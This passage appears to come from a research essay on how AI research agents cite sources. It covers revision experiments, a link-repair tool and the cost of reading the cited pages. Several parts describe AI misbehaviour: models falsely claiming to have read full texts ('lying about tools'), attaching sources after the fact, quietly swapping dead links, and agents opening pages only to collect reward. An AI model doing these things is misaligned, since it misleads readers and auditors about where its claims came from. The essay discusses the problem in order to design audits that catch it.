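The software should take the labels from the log rather than ask the model what it read. In OpenAI's samples of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues' grader classified about 207 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 as "lying about tools", up from 65 for GPT-5.2. That is only about one reply in 480, but a research report can contain dozens of citations, and a false "full text" label would be worse than no label.

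If pages are stored, as in the design by Liu and colleagues, an auditor can later check these labels against the text as the agent found it.

Storing the text takes little space, since the documents cited in a typical Luna report on ResearcherBench would take up roughly half a megabyte as plain text. Copyright and privacy are more likely obstacles, especially for subscription articles or pages containing personal information. Stored pages help only if somebody audits a sample of reports and the developer changes the agent in response to any problems the auditor finds.

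### Revising the report afterwards

Another approach is to have the agent write its report as usual, then give it the sources and have it revise. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this with the reports that Luna and Sonnet 5 had written for ResearcherBench. The models revised their reports without web search and were given either no new material, the full text of the cited documents, or evidence extracted from those documents.

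GPT-5 then scored the reports against criteria that experts had written for each question. Luna's original reports scored 68.3 and Sonnet 5's scored 64.4. The table shows how much material each model received, how many points it gained, and how long its revised reports were relative to the originals.

| Material for the revision | Luna, tokens | Luna, gain | Luna, length | Sonnet 5, tokens | Sonnet 5, gain | Sonnet 5, length |
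|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | +0.4 | 1.6× | none | +1.1 | 1.5× |
| Cited documents | 117,000 | +4.1 | 2.2× | 324,000 | +9.7 | 2.4× |
| Extracted evidence | 11,000 | +4.4 | 2.0× | 65,000 | +12.0 | 2.9× |

The gains without new material were small enough to be due to chance, so a second draft alone doesn't explain the improvement, and the models needed text from their sources. The revised reports were also much longer, which may have helped them meet more of the criteria, but length can't be the whole explanation because the reports revised without new material were at least one and a half times as long as the originals.

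The extracted evidence, which came from the smoothing procedure, worked about as well as the full documents for Luna and somewhat better for Sonnet 5, with a tenth to a fifth of the tokens. One reason may be that it included the findings against each conclusion, which search snippets tend to leave out.

The smaller number of tokens covers only the revision, however. Extracting the evidence beforehand took far more reading than giving the model the documents once. Luna's reports had about seven main conclusions each, and each conclusion required two passes through all the cited documents. At 117,000 tokens per pass, that comes to more than 1.6 million tokens per report. The researchers used a smaller model for the extraction, which lowers the price, and they needed the evidence for their smoothing scores anyway. A developer who wanted the evidence only for revision would have to pay for the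 whole extraction.

The expert criteria measure a report's overall quality, including whether it covers the right points, so a gain of 12 points doesn't mean that 12% more citations became accurate or that the claims now came from the cited pages. The study's separate experiment with smoothing scores is better evidence that source text makes conclusions more accurate, at least when the model is also told to match its claims to the evidence.

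### Repairing a citation after the claim

Some later checks only fix broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether an address works and looks up dead ones in a web archive. Each model answered 435 questions and could replace bad links before finishing. The share of cited addresses that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

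This is a large improvement for readers who click the links. But a model can fix a dead link by finding another page that seems to agree with its sentence, without reading the new page or changing the sentence. The link then works, and the page may even support the claim, but the claim didn't come from that page. If the model wrote the sentence from memory, the repair makes this harder to notice, because the dead link would have warned the reader.

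A check for support can also lead to post-rationalization, because it may find a passage that fits a sentence that was already written and attach it as the source. This still helps a reader who only wants evidence.

A revision can accomplish more if the agent is willing to change what it wrote. When the agent in the invented log reads the full guideline and reverses its sentence about the maximum dose, the new sentence is based on the page, although the original citation was based on too little text. The log should therefore keep the first draft and mark which pages the agent read only during the revision, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a later check for the original research.

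### The cost of reading, and openings made only for the rule

At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, reading every cited document once would cost about 35 cents for a typical Luna report and 97 cents for a typical Sonnet 5 report. An agent that keeps the documents in its context may have to process them again at each later step, which would multiply the cost unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

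That is little for a report on a medical treatment but a lot for a casual question about a film. The citation check can limit the work by reopening only pages whose claims need more access than the agent had. In the invented log, it did not reopen the health agency's page. A developer could reduce the work further by checking only a report's main conclusions, but the check would then miss false details elsewhere.

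A harder problem is that an agent may open pages only to satisfy the rule. If its reward goes up with every opened page, it can request ten pages, ignore their contents and write the same report anyway. The browser calls that contained only calculations show that a tool call doesn't prove the agent read a page. A fixed quota would also fill the agent's context with pages it doesn't need, which could make its answers less accurate.

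A reward based on the citation check would be harder to game. For example, a correct answer could earn a bonus that rises with the share of its citations that pass. But an agent could get the full bonus by citing one easy fact and leaving everything else uncited. The reward would also have to penalise claims that need a citation but don't have one, and the judge would have to recognise those claims reliably.

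Agents would probably still open some pages only to confirm sentences they had already written. This does much less harm if the check compares each sentence with the page's text and makes the agent rewrite any that conflict with it. If the iron article loads, the agent has to rewrite "Iron tablets relieve fatigue in adults", whatever its reason for opening the page.
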